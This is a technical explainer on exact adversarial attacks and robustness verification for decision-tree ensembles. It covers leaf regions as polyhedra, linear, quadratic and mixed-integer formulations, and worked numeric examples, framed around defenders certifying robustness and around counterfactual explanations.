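# Exact adversarial attacks on decision-tree ensembles through linear constraints on leaf regions

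## What an exact attack on a tree ensemble computes

An exact adversarial attack on a trained decision-tree ensemble computes the smallest change to a given input that changes the model's decision, and proves that no smaller change would do so. Tree ensembles are a standard choice for tabular data, with uses such as credit scoring and network intrusion detection, and this computation is often feasible for them. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) points out that it is generally not feasible for state-of-the-art neural networks. Trees differ because a tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same leaf, and a short list of linear inequalities describes those inputs exactly.

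The people who run exact attacks are mostly defenders, who want to measure a model's robustness without relying on the strength of a particular heuristic attack.

### Trees, forests and boosted ensembles

Each internal node of a decision tree applies one test to an input's features (its measured attributes, such as income or packet size) and sends the input left or right depending on the result. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed label or score. Single trees are easy to read but often predict poorly, so practitioners combine many of them into an ensemble. A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random sample of the data and with random subsets of the features, and then combines their predictions. Gradient boosting trains its trees one after another. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proving that a boosted model was trained honestly, describes each new tree as correcting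 the current ensemble's remaining errors. XGBoost is a widely used boosting program.

An attack on the trained model can ignore this difference in training, because forests and boosted ensembles reach their decisions in the same way. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) represents every leaf by a vector with one number per class. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the model adds up the vectors of those leaves and predicts the class with the largest total. With two classes, a single number per leaf is enough, and the sign of the sum determines the prediction. Majority voting fits the same scheme. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard voting, where each tree gives one point to a single class, from soft voting, where each tree spreads graded scores over the classes.

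Most tree software uses axis-parallel splits, which compare one feature with a threshold, such as "income ≤ 40,000". An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, such as "0.6 × income − 0.4 × debt ≤ 10,000". On a plot of two features, axis-parallel splits cut the plane into rectangles, while oblique splits can cut it at any angle. Yang and colleagues prove their results for linear decision trees, which allow both. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) left out oblique splits, remarking that ensembles seldom use them, partly because such trees take more work to build.

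The term "linear decision tree" is easily confused with a tree that has a linear or logistic regression in each leaf. The methods described here do not cover such trees, because their score depends on where a point lies within a leaf as well as on which leaf it reaches.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

Let f(x) be the label the model gives to an input x. Another input z is adversarial for x if f(z) ≠ f(x). The comparison is with the model's prediction at x, not the true label, so if the model misclassifies x, an adversarial z may be an input that it classifies correctly. Kantchelian et al. and Yang et al. both avoided this by measuring robustness only at inputs that their models classified correctly.

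The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change z − x that leads to an adversarial z. Its size is the robustness radius of the model at x:

ρ(f, x) = min ‖z − x‖ over all z with f(z) ≠ f(x).

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change, and the answer depends on which norm is used. Suppose a model has two features and three trees with one split each. Tree 1 outputs +1 if x₁ > 0.5 and −1 otherwise. Tree 2 does the same for x₂ > 0.5, and tree 3 for x₁ > 0.7. At the input (0.2, 0.2), all three trees output −1, so the sum is −3 and the decision is negative. The decision turns positive once two trees output +1. One way is to raise both features by a little over 0.3, which flips trees 1 and 2. The other is to raise only x₁, by a little over 0.5, which flips trees 1 and 3.

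| Norm | What it measures | Raise both features by 0.3 | Raise x₁ alone by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| L∞ (L-infinity) | largest change to any one feature | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The change to x₁ alone is smaller under L0 and L1, while the change to both features is smaller under L2 and L∞. Kantchelian and colleagues describe the same tendencies in general. L0 leads to changes in few features by any amount, and L1 also leads to changes in few features but limits the amounts. L2 leads to small changes that are less concentrated, and L∞ spreads the change evenly. If every feature is either 0 or 1, the L∞ distance between two different inputs is always 1, so it can't show which change is smaller. The choice of norm can't be computed, because it is an assumption about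 how hard different changes are for the attacker.

The change in the example must be a little over 0.3 because the test x₁ > 0.5 still fails at exactly x₁ = 0.5. An L∞ change of 0.3 therefore does not flip the decision, but any larger change to both features does. No smallest successful change exists, so the robustness radius is the limit, 0.3. In practice, a program moves the feature value past the threshold by a small guard value; Kantchelian and colleagues used 0.0001.

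Much the same minimisation is used outside security to find counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to differ for a decision to change, such as what a refused loan applicant would need to change to be approved. Khouna and colleagues define the optimal one as the nearest input that the model assigns to a desired class, subject to limits on what the person can change. With two classes and no such limits, the difference between this input and the original is the minimal adversarial perturbation.

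### Why gradients do not help, and why the attack needs the whole model

Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase the model's error. In the example above, the score is −3 at every point with x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5, so the gradient inside that region is zero and gives no direction to follow. At the region's edge the score jumps by 2, so the gradient does not exist there.

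Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how badly this can mislead an evaluation. They attacked an XGBoost model that detects phishing web addresses and averaged its accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. The model's accuracy on clean data was 0.981. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by nudging features and recording how the loss changes, the average was 0.980, and the result stayed flat when they raised the number of steps from 20 to 200. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that increase the loss, lowered the average to 0.362.

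These are single runs on 300 test examples, and the two attacks had different query budgets, with ZOO's being larger. The gap is too wide for these details to explain. But 0.362 is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because Square Attack is a random search. A better search might lower the accuracy further, by an amount this experiment doesn't measure.

An exact attack uses no gradients but needs every threshold and leaf score in the model. The security literature calls this the white-box setting, as opposed to the black-box setting, in which an attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. A defender who owns the model already has this access. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed it because they wanted to establish the robustness of the model, not the skill of an attacker with partial knowledge. No attacker can find an adversarial input closer than the closest one that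 exists, so the robustness radius also holds against attackers who can only send queries, provided they can make only the same kinds of change. The radius does not indicate how much work a less informed attacker would need to find an adversarial input at that distance.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact answers

An adversarial input found by any method gives an upper bound on the robustness radius. Suppose an attack on the three-tree model finds the point (0.75, 0.2). The decision there is positive and the L∞ distance from (0.2, 0.2) is 0.55, so the radius is at most 0.55.

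A verifier proves that no adversarial input lies within a certain distance, which gives a lower bound on the radius. In the example, no change of 0.25 or less per feature crosses any threshold, so the radius is at least 0.25. An attack gives an upper bound instead, and *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets out these two roles. A weak attack gives too high a bound and overstates the model's robustness, while a loose verifier understates it. Understating robustness is the safer error, but it can still lead someone to discard a good model.

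An exact attack finds an adversarial input just beyond 0.3 and shows that none is nearer. Yang and colleagues therefore note that an optimal attack also certifies the radius. The regions on which the model is constant cover the whole input space without overlapping. The attack finds the point nearest to the original input in every region with a different label and keeps the closest of these points, so no closer adversarial input can exist.

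Even for a single tree, an inexact attack can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On a diabetes dataset with features scaled between 0 and 1, Yang and colleagues measured an average L∞ distance of 0.085 with their exact attack, 0.133 with a black-box attack and 0.237 with an older heuristic for decision trees. The older heuristic alone would therefore have overestimated the tree's robustness by a factor of nearly three.

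Instead of computing the radius, an attack can check whether any adversarial input lies within a fixed distance ε. If one does, the radius is at most ε; otherwise, it is at least ε. Chen and colleagues observe that repeating this check while halving the interval of possible values gives the radius to any desired precision. Gerlach and colleagues add that a single check is potentially much easier than finding the optimum, which matters to anyone who only needs to know whether a model withstands changes of a given size.

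### Linear, quadratic and mixed-integer programs

Exact attacks hand most of their work to standard optimisation software, which accepts problems in a few fixed forms.

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function of real-valued variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle large instances quickly. Finding the point in one leaf region nearest to x in the L1 or L∞ norm is a linear program.

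A quadratic program keeps the linear constraints but allows squares and products of variables in the objective. The squared L2 distance is one such objective. It is convex (bowl-shaped), so any local minimum a solver finds is also the global minimum.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values, often just 0 or 1. These variables can represent choices, such as whether a given test in a tree comes out true. A typical solver fixes some of these choices, solves the remaining linear program, and discards any set of choices that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. This search can take exponential time in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so there is probably no method that is fast on every ensemble.

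### Exact attacks from 2016 to 2026

Kantchelian and colleagues published the MILP attack in 2016. It works for all four norms in the table above on ensembles with axis-parallel splits. They knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles. It used a genetic algorithm to disguise malicious PDF files, a method that could not guarantee minimal solutions.

Chen and colleagues followed in 2019 with a verifier that treats leaf regions as boxes and searches a graph of which boxes overlap. It can find the exact radius for small problems, and for large ensembles it gives lower bounds in a fraction of the MILP's running time. In 2020, Yang and colleagues presented a region-based attack that solves one small convex problem per region and keeps the nearest result. It is the most general of the three methods because it handles oblique splits and even nearest-neighbour classifiers, but large forests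 have too many regions for it to be practical, so Yang and colleagues used an approximation for them. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of models that predict ground movement in earthquakes, lists later tools that address a wider range of questions, including Veritas, which checks properties beyond adversarial robustness, and VoTE, which was built for safety-critical autonomous systems.

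The 2016 formulation is still in use. In 2025 Gerlach and colleagues used it, with the open-source solver SCIP, to verify forests and boosted trees trained for robustness by various methods. In 2026 Khouna and colleagues compared a MILP with three other exact approaches on ten datasets. Constraint programming, which uses logical deduction to narrow each variable's possible values, did best overall, though the MILP was competitive in some settings. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trains boosted trees so that rejected applicants can reverse the decision by making a manageable change. It uses an exact MILP alongside two faster methods, one of which is a certifier that runs in milliseconds but can miss a manageable change that exists.

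Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used the MILP for the usual defender's reason, to find out whether a model was robust or the attack on it was poor. His random forest and XGBoost intrusion detectors still caught about 99.7% of attack traffic after heuristic searches had altered it, by amounts that at most roughly doubled a typical feature. As the phishing experiment shows, a poor attack can also produce a figure like that. So Zaro solved the exact problem within the same limits, and certified detection of at least 99.8% for the forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. At a larger perturbation size, the certified figures were 98.8% and 99.3%. Over all runs, the solver found 55 genuine evasions and left 49 cases undecided, some because time ran out. Zaro had not expected the trees to be so robust. He guessed, but did not test, that many of their splits use features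 that his attacker was not allowed to change.

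## Describing one tree's leaves by inequalities and finding the nearest point

An exact attack on a single tree requires describing each leaf's region as a list of inequalities, which come from the tests on the path to that leaf.

### From a path of tests to a region

Each internal node of a linear decision tree tests whether a·z ≤ b, where a is a list of weights, one per feature, and a·z is the weighted sum of the features of an input z. Inputs that satisfy the test go left, and the rest go right. An axis-parallel split is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

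An input reaches a given leaf exactly when it gets the same result as the leaf's path at every node. Where the path goes left, the input must satisfy a·z ≤ b, and where the path goes right, it must satisfy a·z > b. Yang and colleagues collect the weights of the satisfied tests as the rows of a matrix A⁺ and their thresholds in a vector b⁺. They collect the violated tests in the same way in A⁻ and b⁻. The leaf region is then the set of all z with

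A⁺z ≤ b⁺ and A⁻z > b⁻.

Each of these inequalities holds on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line with two features and a hyperplane in general. The region is the overlap of the permitted sides, so it is a polyhedron. It is also convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A path in a tree of depth D contains at most D tests, so at most D inequalities describe each region, however many leaves the tree has.

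The leaf regions cover the whole input space without overlapping. Every input either passes or fails each test, so it follows one path to one leaf. The paths to any two leaves split at some node, where all inputs in one region pass the test and all inputs in the other fail it.

Our example, tree A, has two tests. The root tests whether x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Inputs that fail go to leaf A3, and the rest go to a second test, x₁ ≤ 1.1, which separates leaf A1 from leaf A2.

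| Leaf | Label | Region |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | positive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ ≤ 1.1 |
| A2 | negative | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ > 1.1 |
| A3 | positive | x₁ + x₂ > 4 |

For leaf A2, A⁺ is the single row (1, 1) with threshold 4, and A⁻ is the single row (1, 0) with threshold 1.1. The input (2, 1) lies in A2, because 2 + 1 ≤ 4 and 2 > 1.1. The tree therefore labels it negative, and an attack has to move it into A1 or A3.

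### Axis-parallel splits give boxes

If every split is axis-parallel, each inequality bounds a single feature from above or below. The region is then a box, with one interval (l, r] for each feature, where either end may be infinite. Chen and colleagues compute the boxes from the root downwards. The root's box is the whole space. At a node that compares feature t with a threshold η, each child takes over its parent's box with one change:

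- in the left child, the upper end r of feature t's interval becomes min(r, η);
- in the right child, the lower end l of feature t's interval becomes max(l, η).

Consider a small axis-parallel tree with three tests. The root tests whether x₁ ≤ 0.5 and sends inputs that pass to a negative leaf. Inputs that fail go to a second test, x₁ ≤ 0.8, and those that fail again go to a positive leaf. Inputs that pass the second test go to a third, x₂ ≤ 0.5, which leads to a negative leaf if true and a positive leaf if false.

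On the path to the first positive leaf, the interval for x₁ shrinks from (−∞, ∞) to (0.5, ∞) and then to (0.8, ∞), while x₂ stays unbounded. Taking the maximum of the lower bounds removes the root's test, which is redundant because any x₁ above 0.8 is also above 0.5. The box of the other positive leaf is (0.5, 0.8] for x₁ and (0.5, ∞) for x₂.

With d features, a box needs at most 2d bounds, however deep the tree is. An oblique leaf is harder to simplify because whether one of its inequalities is redundant depends on all the others together, and checking each one generally takes a separate linear program. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, suggest storing the inequalities with each leaf and removing redundant ones in advance to speed up later searches.

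### The nearest point as a linear or quadratic program

Let x be the original input and z the unknown point in a leaf region. The problem is to minimise ‖z − x‖ subject to A⁺z ≤ b⁺ and A⁻z ≥ b⁻. The second constraint was originally strict (A⁻z > b⁻), but solvers do not accept strict inequalities. The solution may therefore lie on the region's edge, in which case its distance is a limit approached by points inside the region.

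The constraints are already linear, but the norm contains absolute values or squares. For L∞, Yang and colleagues add a variable t that is at least as large as the change to any feature, and minimise t. At the optimum, t equals the largest change, because any higher value would leave room to lower it. For L1, they add one such variable per feature and minimise the sum. With m inequalities for the leaf, the programs look like this:

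| Norm | Minimise | Constraints besides the leaf's own | Variables | Total constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | t | −t ≤ zⱼ − xⱼ ≤ t for every feature j | d + 1 | m + 2d |
| L1 | t₁ + … + t_d | −tⱼ ≤ zⱼ − xⱼ ≤ tⱼ for every feature j | 2d | m + 2d |
| L2 | (z₁ − x₁)² + … + (z_d − x_d)² | none | d | m |

The first two are linear programs and the third is a quadratic program. Minimising the squared distance gives the same point as minimising the distance and avoids the square root. This point is the Euclidean projection of x onto the polyhedron. There are specialised algorithms for finding it, such as the one in *Projection onto a Polyhedron That Exploits Sparsity*, but a general solver is sufficient for leaf regions.

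These programs are small. Yang and colleagues used diabetes data with 8 features and limited their trees to depth 5. The L∞ program for one leaf therefore has 9 variables and at most 21 constraints, and each tree has at most 32 leaves.

L0 does not fit this scheme because the number of changed features is not a convex function of z. For an oblique leaf, an optimization program would also need integer variables to represent which features change.

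For leaf A3 and the input (2, 1), the L∞ program minimises t subject to z₁ + z₂ ≥ 4, −t ≤ z₁ − 2 ≤ t and −t ≤ z₂ − 1 ≤ t. The input's features add up to 3, and changing each by at most t can raise the total to at most 3 + 2t. Reaching 4 therefore requires t ≥ 0.5, and the point (2.5, 1.5) achieves this minimum. The same point is nearest in L2, at a distance of √0.5, or about 0.707. In L1 the distance is 1, because the two changes must add up to at least 1, and any split of an increase of 1 between the features achieves it.

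### One inequality, and several at once

Leaf A3 has only one inequality, so a formula can replace the solver. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the same formula to attack neural networks. It treats the network as linear near the current input, applies the formula, and repeats from the new point. A leaf region doesn't need this approximation because its boundaries are already flat.

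Suppose the weighted sum w·x falls short of the required value by s. The distance to the boundary is s divided by

- the sum of the absolute weights for L∞,
- the square root of the sum of the squared weights for L2,
- the largest absolute weight for L1.

The formula holds for L∞ because changing every feature by at most t can raise the weighted sum by at most t times the sum of the absolute weights. In leaf A3, the shortfall is 1 and both weights are 1, so the formula gives distances of 1/2 for L∞, 1/√2 for L2 and 1 for L1, as before.

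When the weights differ, the norm also determines which features to change and by how much. Suppose 2x₁ + x₂ must increase by 1. The smallest L∞ change raises both features by 1/3. The smallest L2 change is proportional to the weights, raising x₁ by 0.4 and x₂ by 0.2. The smallest L1 change raises only x₁, by 0.5, because raising x₁ increases the sum twice as much as raising x₂ by the same amount.

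The formula can underestimate the distance to a leaf that has several inequalities. Suppose a further test split A3 at x₁ ≤ 2, and take the part where x₁ ≤ 2 holds. The input (2, 1) violates only x₁ + x₂ > 4, and the formula puts that boundary at an L∞ distance of 0.5. But moving that distance leads to (2.5, 1.5), where x₁ is too large. The nearest boundary point with x₁ ≤ 2 is (2, 2), at a distance of 1. A linear program finds this point because it applies all the inequalities together.

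Finding the nearest point outside a region is easier than finding the nearest point inside one. An input leaves a region as soon as it crosses any one boundary, so the distance out is the distance to the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this fact for linear classifiers with several classes, where the inputs of one class form a single polyhedron. For a tree, the distance out of the input's own leaf is a quick lower bound on the robustness radius, because the label can't change while the input stays in that leaf. The radius may be larger because the neighbouring leaf may have the same label.

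A similar bound can save work when searching other leaves. To enter a leaf's region, the input must cross every boundary it is on the wrong side of, so the region is at least as far away as the farthest of those boundaries. If that distance exceeds the smallest distance found so far, a program can skip the leaf without calling the solver.

### A closed formula for boxes

For a box, the nearest point needs no solver at all. Each feature can be set separately:

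- if xⱼ is below the interval, set zⱼ to the lower end lⱼ;
- if xⱼ is above the interval, set zⱼ to the upper end rⱼ;
- otherwise, leave zⱼ = xⱼ.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write this as a median, since zⱼ is always the middle value of xⱼ, lⱼ and rⱼ. Chen and colleagues used the rule for L∞, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extended it to every Lp norm from L0 to L∞. The rule works for all of these norms because it makes every feature's change as small as the box allows, and increasing a change never lowers an Lp norm. In oblique regions, the changes can't all be minimized at once, since a smaller change to one feature may require a larger change to another.

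The rule takes one step per feature, so finding the distances to all the boxes of a tree with n leaves and d features takes time proportional to n × d.

The cost must also treat the features separately. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada consider a more general quadratic cost, in which changing two features together may have a lower or higher cost than changing each alone. In a grey-scale image, for example, changes to neighbouring pixels can have a lower cost than changes to scattered ones. With such a cost, finding the nearest point requires a quadratic program even when the region is a box.

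They also state that for axis-parallel trees the solution is the same under L1 and squared L2 distance. That is true within one leaf, but it can fail for the tree as a whole, because the norm can affect which leaf is nearest. The small axis-parallel tree described earlier is a counterexample. From the input (0, 0), its two positive leaves have these distances:

| Positive leaf | Nearest point | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
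|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 < x₁ ≤ 0.8 and x₂ > 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

The first leaf is nearer in L1, and the second is nearer in L2 and L∞. A program can therefore reuse each leaf's nearest point for every norm, but it has to compare the leaves' distances again for each norm.

### The complete attack on one tree

The attack on a single tree is now short:

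1. Run x through the tree and record its label.
2. For every leaf with a different label, find the nearest point in its region, using the closed formula for a box and a linear or quadratic program otherwise. Skip the leaf if the region is empty.
3. Return the closest of these points and its distance.

For tree A and the input (2, 1), the candidate leaves in step 2 are A1 and A3. The nearest point in A1 is (1.1, 1). It differs from the input only in x₁, which is 0.9 lower, so the distance is 0.9 in all three norms.

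| Leaf | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1 |

The robustness radius is 0.5 in L∞ and 0.707 in L2, and both attacks move the input into A3. In L1, the radius is 0.9 and the attack moves the input into A1.

The nearest point need not be unique. In L∞, every point (1.1, z₂) with z₂ between 0.1 and 1.9 is also 0.9 away from the input and lies in A1. A linear-programming solver may return any of them, including points that change x₂ unnecessarily. This doesn't affect the radius, but it matters to anyone who reads the result as a list of the features an attacker must change.

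The result is optimal because the leaf regions cover the whole input space. Yang and colleagues prove that the running time is the number of regions times a polynomial in the number of features and inequalities. A single tree has one region per leaf, so the attack is efficient on single trees. They also report that the attack gave the same results on single trees as the MILP attack of Kantchelian and colleagues, which is a useful check because the two methods work differently.

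Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out that the search over leaves is valid for any tree that sends each input to exactly one leaf, even if its tests are not linear. Non-linear tests do, however, change the difficulty of the problem inside each leaf. In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026), for example, the inputs to the trees are the constraints of an optimisation problem, and each test checks whether a fixed candidate solution satisfies all of those constraints at once. The inputs that pass a test satisfy several inequalities and so still form a polyhedron, but an input fails if it violates any one of them, so a leaf reached by failing a test is usually not convex. The paper still goes through the leaves with the wanted label one by one, but it solves an approximation of the problem in each.

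An earlier version of the attack appeared in work on game-playing programs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that played the video game Pong. They then measured how far the game's state could shift before the tree chose a different move. They solved one L∞ linear program per leaf and kept the smallest result. (The paper prints the objective as a maximum, but the distance to the closest point is a minimum.)

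On 2018 hardware, this took just under 3 seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes and 36 to 40 seconds for one with 7,967, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the tree's size. By comparison, Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states for a network that played the same game. It timed out after an hour on the fifth, although it only had to find the distance to within 0.1. The tree used only axis-parallel splits, so the closed formula for boxes would have given the same distances without any linear programs.

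### Targeted attacks and fixed distances

The attack described so far succeeds if the label changes to any other label. A targeted attack requires a particular label, such as "approved" in a model that can also output "refused" or "refer to a manager". Yang and colleagues adapt the method by searching only the leaves with the target label, which may mean solving far fewer programs. The two attacks are the same when there are only two classes. When there are more, the ordinary radius is the smallest of the targeted distances.

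Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also allow the target to be a set of acceptable classes, or give each class its own penalty, which the program adds to its objective. The label is constant within a leaf, so any penalty is constant there too, and neither extension makes the problem inside the leaf harder.

A user who only wants to know whether the label can change within a distance ε can stop at the first leaf that is close enough. For a box, the user computes the distance and compares it with ε. For an oblique leaf under L∞, the constant ε replaces the variable t in the linear program, and the solver only has to check whether any point satisfies all the constraints.

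### A linear-time attack for axis-parallel trees

Neighbouring leaves share most of their path, so computing the distance to each box separately repeats a lot of work. Chen and colleagues avoid this by updating the distance during a single walk through the tree, which reduces the running time from proportional to n × d to proportional to n, the number of nodes.

The walk is depth-first, so it explores everything below one child before turning to the other. It keeps the current node's box and the L∞ distance p from x to that box. At the root, the box is the whole space and p is 0. Moving to a child changes one end of one interval. If xⱼ now lies outside that interval, p becomes the larger of its old value and the gap between xⱼ and the new end. Otherwise, p stays the same. The update takes a fixed number of steps, however many features there are. If the interval is empty, no input can reach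 that child and the walk skips it.

At a leaf with a different label, the method compares p with the smallest distance found so far and keeps the smaller. On the way back up the tree, it restores the interval it changed. The smallest distance has to start at infinity. Chen and colleagues' printed listing starts it at 0, so a program that copied this would report a radius of 0 for every input.

For the small axis-parallel tree and the input (0, 0), the walk goes as follows:

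| Step | Change to the box | p | Smallest distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | 0 | ∞ |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 true: negative leaf | upper end of x₁ becomes 0.5 | 0 | ∞ |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 false | lower end of x₁ becomes 0.5 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| x₁ ≤ 0.8 true | upper end of x₁ becomes 0.8 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| x₂ ≤ 0.5 true: negative leaf | upper end of x₂ becomes 0.5 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| x₂ ≤ 0.5 false: positive leaf | lower end of x₂ becomes 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
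| x₁ ≤ 0.8 false: positive leaf | lower end of x₁ becomes 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The answer, 0.5, matches the earlier calculation. A program could have skipped the last step because boxes only shrink on the way down, so p never decreases. Once p reaches the smallest distance found so far, nothing further down that branch can improve the result.

Chen and colleagues give the method for L∞ only, but the same idea works for L1 and L2. The program keeps a running sum of absolute changes for L1, or of squared changes for L2, and replaces the contribution of the one feature whose interval has changed. This update doesn't work as it stands for oblique splits, because a new oblique inequality can move the nearest point in every feature at once, and one stored number is then not enough to update the distance.

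### Counterfactual explanations for oblique trees

Much of the work on single oblique trees comes from research on counterfactual explanations, which solves the same problem for a different purpose. A small change helps an attacker avoid detection, whereas a loan applicant wants one because circumstances are hard to change.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's image experiments show how close the two problems are. Using MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they searched for the smallest change that would make an oblique tree classify one digit as another. The changed images were barely distinguishable from the originals, so they worked as adversarial examples but did not show what the other digit looks like. Restricting the search to real images from the dataset produced recognisable digits, but these were much farther from the originals.

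An applicant may also have two needs that a defender computing the robustness radius does not. The applicant may want several options, so the method can return the best point from every leaf with the desired label, ordered from the smallest change to the largest. These options often differ a lot because the leaves tend to lie far apart. The applicant may also want to qualify with something to spare, so the method can move every boundary of the region inwards by a chosen margin.

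Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada trained their oblique trees with tree alternating optimisation (TAO), which starts with a complete tree and improves its nodes one at a time. The standard CART method instead grows a tree from the root and never revisits a split. On MNIST, their oblique tree had a test error of 5.2% at depth 9, compared with 11.9% at depth 19 for an axis-parallel CART tree. A random forest had a lower error than both, at 3.1%. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the oblique tree and the CART tree were almost equal, at 14.6% and 14.7%.

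The shallower tree matters for the attack as well as for accuracy, because it limits the number of leaves to search. Each oblique leaf requires solving a linear or quadratic program, whereas a box has a closed formula, but a tree of depth 9 has at most 512 leaves. In 2021, using the commercial solver Gurobi, the search on the oblique MNIST tree took an average of 40 milliseconds per image for L2 and 580 for L1. It took 2 to 4 milliseconds on a breast cancer dataset with nine features, and 570 to 810 milliseconds on Adult, where categorical features such as occupation make the problem in each leaf a mixed-integer one. The paper summarizes these times as a few milliseconds per input, which understates them for the larger datasets, though all of them are under a second.

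The same paper corrects an earlier claim that Feature Tweaking, a 2017 method for finding counterfactuals in forests, is optimal when the forest is a single axis-parallel tree. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared it with their exact search on six datasets, and on five of them it found larger changes on average than the exact search did. On the sixth, Adult, it reached the desired class for only 28% of the inputs, so its average isn't comparable. It also failed on most inputs in a credit dataset. These were the only two datasets with categorical features. Feature Tweaking handles only continuous features, so the experimenters had to round the categorical ones afterwards, which may partly explain the failures. Rounding can't explain the larger changes on the other four datasets, where all the features were continuous.

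## Combining one leaf from every tree

An ensemble's decision combines the scores of the leaves that an input reaches in all the trees, so moving the input to a leaf with the opposite label in one tree may not change the decision. An exact attack therefore searches combinations of leaves, one from each tree.

### How an ensemble divides the input space

Yang and colleagues prove a lemma that extends the description of leaf regions from one tree to many. An ensemble of T linear decision trees, each with at most L leaves and depth at most D, divides the input space into at most L^T regions. Its output is constant on each region, and at most TD linear inequalities describe each one.

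Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so it belongs to exactly one leaf combination. Each of the T trees has at most L leaves, so there are at most L^T combinations. An input belongs to a given combination exactly when it satisfies the inequalities of all T leaves, and each leaf contributes at most D inequalities. The region of inputs belonging to a combination is therefore the intersection of T polyhedra, which is also a polyhedron. All inputs in this region have the same T leaf scores, so they have the same sum and the same decision.

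If all splits are axis-parallel, the intersection is again a box, so 2d bounds still suffice however many trees there are.

### The example with three trees

Suppose that tree A from the previous section now has scores in its leaves and belongs to an ensemble with two small trees:

- Tree A gives +1 in leaf A1, −2 in leaf A2 and +1 in leaf A3.
- Tree B tests whether x₂ ≤ 1.8. It gives −1.5 if so (leaf B1) and +1.5 otherwise (leaf B2).
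- Tree C tests whether x₁ ≤ 0.5. It gives +1 if so (leaf C1) and −1 otherwise (leaf C2).

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 leaf combinations. The table leaves out redundant inequalities and gives distances from the input (2, 1) to the non-empty regions with a positive sum.

| Combination | Sum | Region | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1B1C1 | +0.5 | x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A1B1C2 | −1.5 | 0.5 < x₁ ≤ 1.1, x₂ ≤ 1.8 | | | |
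| A1B2C1 | +3.5 | x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ > 1.8, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| A1B2C2 | +1.5 | 0.5 < x₁ ≤ 1.1, x₂ > 1.8, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | 0.9 | 1.204 | 1.7 |
| A2B1C1 | −2.5 | empty | | | |
| A2B1C2 | −4.5 | x₁ > 1.1, x₂ ≤ 1.8, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | | | |
| A2B2C1 | +0.5 | empty | | | |
| A2B2C2 | −1.5 | x₁ > 1.1, x₂ > 1.8, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 | | | |
| A3B1C1 | +0.5 | empty | | | |
| A3B1C2 | −1.5 | x₂ ≤ 1.8, x₁ + x₂ > 4 | | | |
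| A3B2C1 | +3.5 | x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₁ + x₂ > 4 | 2.5 | 2.915 | 4.0 |
| A3B2C2 | +1.5 | x₁ > 0.5, x₂ > 1.8, x₁ + x₂ > 4 | 0.8 | 0.825 | 1.0 |

The input (2, 1) lies in A2B1C2, where the sum is −4.5. Nine of the twelve combinations are non-empty, and five of those have a positive sum. The nearest of these five is A3B2C2 in all three norms, and (2.2, 1.8) is a nearest point in each. The robustness radius is therefore 0.8 in L∞, 0.825 in L2 and 1.0 in L1.

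For tree A alone, the radii were 0.5, 0.707 and 0.9. The L∞ attack on tree A moved the input to the edge of A3 at (2.5, 1.5). Just beyond that point tree A gives +1, but trees B and C still give −1.5 and −1, so the sum is −1.5 and the decision stays negative. The L1 attack, which lowered x₁ to 1.1, fails against the ensemble for the same reason.

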